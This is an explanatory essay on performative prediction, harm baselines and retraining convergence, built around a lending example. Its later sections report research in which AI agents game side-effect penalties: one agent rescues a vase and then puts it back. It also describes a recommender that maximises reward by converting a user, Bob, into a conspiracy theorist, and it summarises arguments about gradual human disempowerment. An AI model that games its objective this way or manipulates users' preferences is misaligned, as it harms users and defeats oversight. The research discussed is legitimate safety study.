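# Performative prediction and the loss of a pre-deployment baseline

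## Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction occurs when deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. In the usual example, a bank uses past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default (stop repaying), and charges a higher interest rate when the estimate is high. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some applicants default who would have repaid at the ordinary rate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a mathematical framework for such cases. Standard machine learning theory did not cover them because it assumes that the process generating the data stays the same whichever model is deployed.

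The lender's forecast is self-fulfilling because it helps to bring about the event it forecasts. Forecasts can also be self-negating, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A model that flags a discharged patient as likely to return may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A model that forecasts death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A prediction's causal effect on the outcome, called its performative effect, is therefore not harmful in itself, and it is the reason for using the readmission model.

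The lender will at first notice that its model underestimates default among the people it scored as risky, because the model learned from loans made before the new interest rates. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, suggest that the lender could perhaps repair this by making its forecasts conditional on the interest rate. They think a second effect is harder to repair: customers may change their payment habits to score better, and the correlations in the old records then no longer hold. In practice a lender is more likely to refit the model to recent loans. The new model's forecasts reflect the higher default rate and are more accurate, though the interest rate still causes some of the defaults.

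### The distribution map, stability and optimality

A model's parameters θ are the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Each case z consists of features x (such as a loan applicant's income) and an outcome y (default or repayment). A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts the outcome in case z. One example is squared loss, the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0.

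Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on one fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a function, the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases that results from deploying model θ. The people who deploy a model generally do not know this function and learn about it only for the models they have tried. The basic version assumes that the distribution depends only on the model currently deployed, not on earlier deployments or outside causes such as a recession. These are large simplifications, and researchers have since extended the framework to account for earlier deployments.

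The expected loss of a model φ on the data produced under a model θ is

Risk(φ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], where z follows D(θ).

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Here θ enters twice, as the model under evaluation and as a cause of the data. This is why "the best model" can mean two things. A model θ is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that θ itself produces:

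Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every available model φ.

It is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every available model φ.

Stability compares all models on data that already exist, so the bank can check it by refitting the model to current loans and seeing whether it gets the same model. Optimality compares each model under the conditions its own deployment would create. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data from one deployment generally do not show how another model would perform once deployed. They liken stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

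Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one. It can converge only to a stable model, and it does so under suitable conditions, but there is no comparable guarantee that it will reach the optimum.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two properties usually used to evaluate forecasts of yes-or-no events. Forecasts are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 30% of loan applicants with a 30% forecast of default do default. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats calibration as the minimum requirement for a valid probabilistic forecast. Alone, it is a weak requirement. If half of all applicants default, a bank that forecasts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish between applicants.

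Discrimination is the ability to tell cases apart, and it is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant who defaulted had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who repaid, with a tie counting as half. A bank that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every forecast would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

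Under performativity both measures describe the model together with the world that it has helped to make, as a small example shows.

### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Each case has one feature X, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome Y, which is 1 or 0. The model's forecast that Y = 1 is ½ + θX, so θ fixes how far apart the model places the two groups. The true probability is

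½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the difference between the groups that exists regardless of the model, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The loss is squared error. In this example, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2, and the two groups are equal in size. The coin represents a loan, with Y = 1 for default and X = +1 for applicants with poor credit records.

Suppose first that the bank gives everyone a score of one half, so that θ = 0. Then 70% of the X = +1 group default, as do 30% of the other group. An analyst who fitted a model to these data and assumed that scores don't affect defaults would choose the static solution, θ = μ = 0.20, and forecast a 70% default rate for the X = +1 group. Once the bank deploys that model, the rate in that group becomes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 74%.

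A stable model has to forecast the default rate it brings about. This requires θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the bank forecasts a 75% default rate, and the actual rate is also 75%.

For the optimum one needs the performative risk as a function of θ. Since Y is either 0 or 1, (Y − ½)² is always ¼, and multiplying out the squared loss gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2(μ + εθ)θ + θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

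This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333. The forecast default rate for the X = +1 group is then 83.3%, but only 76.7% of the group default.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | Default rate for X = +1 | Expected loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half for everyone | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 | 0.500 |
| Static solution | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 | 0.740 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.750 |
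| Optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 | 0.767 |

The model with the lowest loss is out by almost seven percentage points, but it has the lowest loss because its forecasts make the bank's customers easier to predict. The expected squared loss is the variability of the outcome, q(1 − q) for a default rate q, plus the squared gap between forecast and rate. At the stable point, the gap is zero and the variability is 0.1875. At the optimum, the squared gap adds 0.0044, but the exaggerated forecast pushes the default rate further from one half, where outcomes vary less, and the variability falls to 0.1789.

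Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering: lowering the loss by moving the data towards a more favourable distribution, as opposed to learning the present one. They separate the two by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ, when φ is the model now in use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The part before the bracket is the loss on current data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in loss caused by the shift in the data. While the stable model is in use, the optimum would have a loss of 0.1944 on current data, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimum would then shift the data and lower its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833. An analyst who compared the two models on existing loans would reject the optimum, and one who checked its calibration after deployment would report a fault.

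The same gap matters for anyone who pays forecasters for accuracy. The squared loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reports earn the best expected score as long as the reports cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examine what happens to this incentive when reports can affect the outcome. The incentive fails in the coin example, where a forecaster who knew ε and wanted the best score would announce 83.3% while expecting 76.7%.

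The last three models all rank the cases identically, with X = +1 above X = −1. Their AUC still rises from 0.740 to 0.767, entirely because of changes in who defaults.

The table also has no column that counts default as a harm. From the top row to the bottom, the default rate in the X = +1 group rises from 70% to 76.7%, the rate in the other group falls by the same amount, and the expected loss improves at every step. It is unclear whether 70% is the right baseline, since giving everyone a score of one half already means using a model.

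### Morgenstern's objection and the reply of 1954

Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning existed. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, claimed in a 1928 book that economic theory and statistics could not in principle yield economic forecasts. Some of his reasons had nothing to do with feedback, such as economists' small, heterogeneous samples and the looseness of economic laws (Leonard, 2010, *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*). But Morgenstern also argued that consumers would react to a published forecast and so make it false.

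Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (as translated in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do. Every guess leads to a counter-guess, and he saw no end to the chain.

But reactions to a forecast need not defeat it if the forecaster can allow for them in advance. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, proved that under mild conditions at least one possible forecast would come true even if made public. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version for forecasts of a single number, which needs only the intermediate value theorem from calculus.

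Let p be a published forecast between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(p) be the share that the candidate gets once the voters have heard p. A correct public forecast is a value with R(p) = p. Now follow the difference R(p) − p as p runs from 0 to 1:

- At p = 0 the difference is R(0), which cannot be negative.
- At p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive.
- If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. There the forecast equals the outcome.

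The graph of R starts on or above the diagonal of the unit square and ends on or below it, so if R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the equivalent for forecasts of several quantities at once. In the stable coin example, the response to a forecast p in the X = +1 group is R(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, which meets the diagonal at 75%.

This proof depends on continuity. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the share of drivers who will take the main road. If it announces less than 50%, the road sounds clear and 90% take it; if it announces 50% or more, only 10% do. No announcement comes true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must also know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone ever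 finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed for a model of general exchange under uncertainty that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo's 2025 result removes much of the difficulty. He proved that an algorithm can find calibrated predictions from data as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range, without knowing in advance how outcomes respond to predictions or assuming that the response is continuous. However, the forecasts may have to be random. For example, the navigation service could choose randomly each day between announcing 49% and 50%, with nearly equal probability. Over many days, the average forecast and the average share of drivers on the main road would both be about 49.5%, but on any one day the forecast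 would be wrong by about 40 points.

So Morgenstern's objection does not rule out accurate public forecasts. It remains to ask what their accuracy is worth.

### The prophet's evidence

The 1954 proof guarantees that at least one public forecast will come true. There may be several, and the proof gives no reason to prefer any of them. A bank run is the obvious example, and *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) had already described one. The fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Each withdrawal frightens more of them, the bank cannot pay everyone at once, and within two days it is insolvent. In Simon's terms, "the bank is sound" and "the bank will fail" can both be correct public forecasts, because whichever one the depositors believe comes true. Accuracy alone therefore cannot distinguish the forecast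 that ruined the bank from the one that would have kept it open.

The sociologist Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of the situation that prompts behaviour which makes it come true. He called its validity "specious" and remarked that the prophet will cite "the actual course of events" as proof of having been right all along. Readers of his parable about a bank run know that the rumour of insolvency was false at first only because Merton tells them the bank was solvent before it spread.

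Merton's main application had no such narrator. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, then took work from employers facing strikes, which the unionists could cite as evidence for their claim. To determine whether the exclusion caused the strikebreaking or the reverse, Merton looked at industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers, and reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared there. This evidence is rather weak, since those industries may have differed in other ways, but it is the right kind because it comes from places where people had stopped acting on the prediction.

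The owner of a deployed model is often in the unionists' position. Merton's prophecies and the forecasts of 1954 worked through what people believed, whereas the lender's forecast works through the interest rate, even if the applicant never hears of it. Suppose the bank has used the stable coin model for years, forecasting a 75% default rate for the X = +1 group, and 75% have defaulted. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the scores cause five more defaults per hundred of these applicants than a score of one half for everyone would, but if μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, they cause none. At θ = 0.25 both cases produce exactly the same distribution of features, forecasts and outcomes, so the bank cannot tell them apart however many more loans it observes under this model.

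Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The model's effect on default is not identifiable from the bank's loans under this one model. Perdomo makes a related observation about predictors that are calibrated within subgroups as well as overall. The outcomes behave as though they had been sampled from the forecasts, so an observer could easily conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence on them.

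## The worlds that harm can be measured against

The five extra defaults per hundred that the bank's scores may cause are measured against a world in which everyone gets a score of one half. A critic who says the model has harmed borrowers may instead be comparing the present with the years before the model, or with what the bank would be doing today without it. These comparisons can give different answers, but people call all of them the "baseline".

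### Three baselines

The pre-deployment record is the data the bank collected before it used the model. It describes a world the bank observed, and comparing it with the present shows whether borrowers fare worse than they used to. But other things also change, such as wages, prices and the kind of people who apply, so after a few years a difference between the record and the present may have little to do with the model.

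The no-model world is what would be happening now had the bank never deployed the model. Comparing the actual world with it shows the model's effect. Nobody can observe the no-model world, so the bank has to estimate it, which is possible only under certain conditions. Any estimate goes out of date as circumstances change. The question also becomes vaguer, because after ten years it is hard to say whether the bank would still employ loan officers to set interest rates or would have bought a competitor's model.

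The world under another model matters to a bank deciding whether to switch. The bank can observe it by using the other model for a random share of applicants, though the results also become outdated. Performative optimality is based on similar comparisons, but they measure each model's loss instead of the borrowers' welfare.

To write harm as a formula, let w(z) be the welfare of the person in case z, and let W(D) be its average over a distribution D. The harm of model θ relative to a baseline distribution B is then

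H(θ; B) = W(B) − W(D(θ)).

A positive value means that people are worse off than in the baseline world, and a negative value means that they are better off.

Take the stable coin model, under which 75% of the X = +1 group default, and let each default lower welfare by 1. Suppose that loan officers used to set the interest rates by hand and that 72% of the group defaulted. Since then the economy has worsened, and under the same officers 78% would default today. (The 72% and 78% are invented for the example; the other rates come from the coin example.)

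| Baseline | Default rate for X = +1 | Harm of the stable model, in defaults per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment record | 72% | +3 |
| No-model world today | 78% | −3 |
| Another model: one half for everyone | 70% | +5 |
| Another model: the performative optimum | 76.7% | −1.7 |

A newspaper that compared old and new loans would find three more defaults per hundred and might blame the model, although the model prevented three. The newspaper's arithmetic would be correct, but it would be mistaking a change over time for an effect of the model. A regulator could accept that the model prevented three defaults per hundred and still object that giving everyone a score of one half would prevent five more.

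The sign also depends on whose welfare counts. Across all applicants, the changes in the two groups cancel out, so the total harm relative to any other coin model is zero.

### Switching the model off

An obvious way to observe the no-model world is to stop using the model. This works in the basic framework because it assumes that earlier deployments don't affect the current distribution; Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a distribution map stateless. If the loan officers count as one more "model", θ₀, then the same distribution, D(θ₀), describes the old record, the no-model world today and the world after the bank withdraws its model. The bank could therefore recover its missing baseline by returning to the loan officers for one round of lending.

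Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. People who want a loan change their habits gradually, starting from the habits they already have, and some hear about a new model later than others. The authors therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next distribution from the model and the current distribution:

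dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

In one of their examples, the new distribution is a mixture of the old one and the response to the current model:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

With δ = 1 there is no memory, as in the basic framework. With δ = 0.2, suppose the bank has used the stable coin model for years and then switches to a score of one half for everyone. The default rate in the X = +1 group falls gradually from 75% towards 70%, reaching 74% after one round, 71.6% after five and 70.5% after ten. A bank that ran the experiment for a single round would conclude that its scores cause one extra default per hundred, when they cause five.

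In this example the trace of the old model fades. Brown and colleagues prove that this happens for every transition map that, under any one model, shrinks the distance between any two populations by at least a fixed factor each round. Every starting distribution then leads to the same final distribution under that model, so past deployments delay the return of the old world but do not prevent it.

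Permanent damage can occur only outside this class. Suppose that in each round the model leads the bank to bar 5% of its remaining customers from credit, while without the model the bank would neither bar nor readmit anyone. After ten rounds, about 40% of the original customers have no access to credit. Switching the model off stops this share from growing but leaves it at 40% for good, whereas in the no-model world it would be zero. An analyst who compared the last round before the switch-off with the first round after it would see no fall in the number of people barred.

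It is hard to know which case a real deployment resembles. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way in practice to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

Their long-run view also leaves out the intermediate rounds that people live through, because they judge a model by its loss on the final distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as choosing a single action in a decision process whose state is the current distribution. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applications by three groups that had identical credit records but reacted to new models at different speeds. Over the first ten rounds, with retraining every round, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. The gap later closed, so a comparison of final distributions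 would miss it.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes further and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It defines a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. A bank could meet this definition whether or not the conditions before it deployed any model can ever return.

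### How definitions of harm choose a default

Philosophers have a standard definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn it into a formula. They compare each person's actual utility with the utility that the same person would have had under a default action, and count only the shortfall:

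harm = E[max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}].

They count gains separately, as benefit, and prove that the difference in expected utility between the action and the default equals benefit minus harm. So the difference H between two distributions is a net figure, in which benefit can offset a good deal of harm.

In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give a survival rate of 80%, but the first harms nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have survived untreated.

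The bank's five extra defaults are ambiguous in the same way. Compared with giving everyone a score of one half, the model might cause five applicants per hundred to default and prevent no defaults. At the other extreme, it might cause all 30 who would have repaid to default and prevent 25 others from defaulting. Even a perfect experiment could not distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same applicant under both models. Richens and colleagues accept that calculating harm requires a causal model as well as data, although they can derive upper bounds without one.

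They also leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she has not harmed him, because the natural default is that she keeps them. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him. Anyone asking about the bank must likewise specify whether the default is the loan officers' rates or another model.

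Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this seems to excuse anyone who takes the default action. A doctor may follow clinical guidelines and cause a rare, severe allergic reaction. The patient has been harmed, but if following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that any action is harmless compared with itself, and that the patient's complaint calls for a different default, which is no treatment.

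Beckers and colleagues prefer a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. The action must also have caused this outcome rather than a better one. On their account, a customer who withholds a tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual. In lending, this shifts the question from what the bank would otherwise have done to what borrowers are entitled to expect, which neither loan records nor experiments can establish.

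The two definitions also differ over harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose that, without the bank's model, a rival lender would have charged the same applicants the same high rate. The applicants would be no better off in the no-model world, so H is zero. Beckers and colleagues discuss a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. They hold that the heart attack harmed him, and their definition gives this result because it lets the analyst hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. By the same reasoning, the bank harmed its borrowers if they could expect an affordable rate. Richens and colleagues can also reach this verdict by measuring only the direct effect and leaving out the path through the rival's reaction.

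But keeping facts fixed can make an act count as harmful when it seems not to be. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. Had the officer tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows the analyst to keep fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so under this definition the officer harmed a soldier he could not have saved. Both approaches therefore require a judgement about which reactions by other people to leave out, and among competing lenders that judgement can decide whether a lender's act counts as harmful.

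### Baselines for AI agents

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, faced a similar choice of baseline when designing AI agents that avoid needless damage. They reduced the agent's reward by a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. Here a badly chosen baseline affects what the agent does as well as how people judge it.

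Experiments in small simulated grid worlds compared three baselines. One of them, the starting state, corresponds to the pre-deployment record. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and eating it is an irreversible change that the agent did not cause. With the starting-state baseline and two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt, even though this did not help with its task. Similarly, a bank that had to keep default rates at their old level would have to counteract every recession.

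The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start, so it corresponds to the no-model world. With this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone. But in another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the penalty treated the rescue as a departure from the baseline, in which the vase broke. The welfare difference H avoids this fault because it counts improvements as negative harm.

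The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would happen if the agent had acted as it did until now and then did nothing. It produced neither fault. For a deployed model, the equivalent is what would happen if the bank switched the model off today.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a weakness of comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. When an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Likewise, if a bank has dismissed its loan officers and depends on its model to keep lending, almost any model will look harmless compared with having none.

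These experiments are proofs of concept. They used a perfect model of the environment to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The owner of a deployed model has no perfect model of the environment, so the experiments leave out the difficulty that matters most here.

### When the yardstick moves too

So far the welfare function w has stayed fixed. That is reasonable for loans, since borrowers generally prefer not to default whatever the bank does, but less so for a system that recommends videos or gives advice, which may change what its users want.

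*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now wants never to see them, but once converted he would always want to. In the example, the first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one +100, judged by his preferences at the time. A system that maximises the total of these values will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

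The system harms Bob according to his original preferences but benefits him according to his new ones. Both assessments compare the same two worlds, with and without the system, so H changes sign even though the baseline stays the same. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

One response is to keep using Bob's initial preferences, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded them, the system would do best by keeping him one and winning him back if he had second thoughts. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. His answers would then confirm the system's choices, much as the data that result from deploying a stable model give no reason to change it.

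Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's preferences would have evolved had the system done nothing. This applies the no-model world to preferences. The comparison can detect influence, but it is a doubtful standard of what is good for people, because it doesn't count the benefit when a tutor or therapist helps them improve on what they would otherwise have wanted. They compared eight possible objectives for such systems and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. One of the cautious objectives requires the system to be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that requirement.

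Many readers will object that the case isn't ambiguous, because Bob's later approval is a product of the manipulation and should count for little. The authors reply that the same mathematical structure also fits stories in which the change seems welcome. If so, the objection may be right about Bob, but it relies on a judgement about legitimate influence that the formal model does not contain. The authors also acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the numbers they chose. They do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

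In Bob's case, someone else, such as a regulator, still has standards that the system has not affected. This may not always be so. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental AI development could erode human influence over key societal systems, even without hostile AI or any single transformative advance, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Societies also rely on these societal systems to decide what counts as harm. A financial regulator that used AI to sort complaints, compile statistics and draft rules might come to judge lending by standards it would not otherwise have adopted. Both the distribution D and the welfare function w would then depend on the adoption of AI, leaving no unaffected society for comparison.

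*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, the predicted catastrophe would become less likely, but the difficulty with standards would remain wherever institutions already relied on AI, though perhaps on a smaller scale. One could also reply that institutions have always changed along with the technologies they regulate, and that new standards are not necessarily worse. Kulveit and colleagues need the stronger claim that people lose influence over how the standards change. They support it mainly by argument and call for more research and data collection. Institutions that have not yet adopted AI would be the most useful place to start, since their pre-deployment record can still be collected.

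## Where repeated retraining leads

The harm a model does depends on the baseline and on which model is in use, and few owners keep the same model permanently. A bank may retrain its model every few months, and if the models eventually stop changing, the last one is performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a process that tends towards an equilibrium, although engineers often regard it as chasing a moving target.

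Stable points matter in practice because routine retraining tends to end at them. The bank can reach one without knowing that its scores affect default. In the coin example, a bank that starts with a score of one half for everyone and refits after each round gets θ = 0.20, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if three numbers stand in the right relation to each other.

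- **Sensitivity, ε.** A distribution map is ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by a distance d moves the data by at most εd. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work (probability mass times the distance it travels) that turns one distribution into the other. A small ε means that people react weakly to changes in the model.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ². The data then have one clear best fit, and a model at a distance r from it has a loss at least (γ/2)r² higher.
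- **Smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data do. A slight shift in the data therefore cannot abruptly change which adjustments would improve the model.

If ε is below γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model.

To see why, let G(θ) be the model that results from refitting to the data produced when θ is deployed. Suppose banks A and B have identical customers and deploy models θ and θ′, which are a distance d apart.

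1. By sensitivity, the two banks' data differ by at most εd.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the expected loss at any given model differs between the two data sets by at most βεd.
3. Bank B refits and gets G(θ′), where the slope on its own data is zero. On bank A's data, the slope at G(θ′) is therefore at most βεd.
4. Bank A's best fit is G(θ). By strong convexity, the slope on bank A's data at a distance r from G(θ) is at least γr. If r is the distance between the two new models, then γr ≤ βεd.

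Dividing by γ gives

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − θ′|.

(If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope there need not be zero, but the same inequality holds.)

When ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining reduces the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, since a stable model is a fixed point of retraining. If bank B already uses the stable model, retraining leaves its model unchanged, while the distance from bank A's model to the stable one falls to at most ρ times its previous value each round. With ρ = ½, ten rounds reduce that distance to less than a thousandth of what it was. In the coin example, γ and β are both 2, so ρ equals ε, or 0.2, and each round closes four fifths of the remaining gap.

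### When retraining does not settle

In the simplest counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1 that forecasts an outcome, scored by squared loss. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. If the first forecast is 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. The outcome is then 1, and the forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0. The model has no stable point, because a stable forecast would have to equal the outcome it produces, and none does. The optimal forecast is ½, which is always wrong by ½ and has a loss of ¼.

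The convergence theorem does not apply here because the response jumps. Moving the forecast from just below ½ to ½ moves the outcome from 1 to 0, so no finite ε is large enough. Farina and Perdomo (2026) argue in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that such jumps arise whenever decision-makers act on a threshold, as when doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. This is clearly right for an individual patient, but it may be too strong for a large population, because if predicted risks are spread out smoothly, a slight change to the model moves only a few patients across the threshold.

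Retraining can also fail when the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is 1 + 2θ and the loss is squared error, then γ = β and ρ = 2. A forecast of −1 is stable, but a bank that starts at 0 gets 1, 3, 7 and 15 as it retrains, moving further from −1 each time. If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail even when the data respond only weakly to the model. With a linear loss, the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although 0 is a stable point. They also show by example that retraining can fail when the loss is not smooth.

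So none of the three conditions can be dropped from the theorem, but retraining may still converge in a particular case that violates them. In a simulation from the same paper, loan applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly, and failed to converge when they reacted strongly. A variant that takes one small step towards the best fit in each round also converged for weak reactions, even though none of the settings met the conditions of the theorem for that variant. The theorem's limit is a worst case, so exceeding it removes a bank's guarantee of convergence but doesn't rule convergence out.

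If the response is strong but has no jumps, a stable point still exists, provided that the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. However, it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point to high precision can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for computing such an equilibrium and doubt that such a method exists.

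### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Convergence would be reassuring if the stable point were also a good model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable point lies close to every optimum in the following sense. Let L bound how fast the loss changes as the data change. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the map is ε-sensitive, then

|optimum − stable point| ≤ 2Lε/γ.

The bound holds because the optimum can outperform the stable model only by changing the data. The stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, so on those data an optimum at a distance d from it has a loss at least (γ/2)d² higher. But the optimum's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so the shift in the data after the optimum is deployed must lower its loss by at least that amount. The data move by at most εd, which changes the loss by at most Lεd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and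 dividing by d gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ. In the coin example, if θ stays between 0 and ½ so that the forecasts are probabilities, the bound is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, then constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In a version with convenient numbers, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

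ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + ½θ².

Here γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. Refitting to the outcome z gives θ = z, and each round therefore multiplies θ by 0.75 until it approaches the only stable point, 0. The performative risk is −0.75θ² + ½θ², or −0.25θ². It is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. A bank that starts with the optimum, θ = 1, and then retrains goes through these rounds:

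| Round | Model θ | Loss on the previous model's data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(A negative loss has no special meaning, since adding a constant to every loss would change nothing.) Each refit has a lower loss than the model it replaces when the bank compares them on existing data. In round 1, the loss falls from −0.250 to −0.281, but deployment then shifts the data and raises it to −0.141, which is worse than before the refit. Repeated retraining leaves the bank with the highest risk of all.

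The gap can be arbitrarily large. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the optimum has a performative risk of −25, while the stable point still has a risk of 0.

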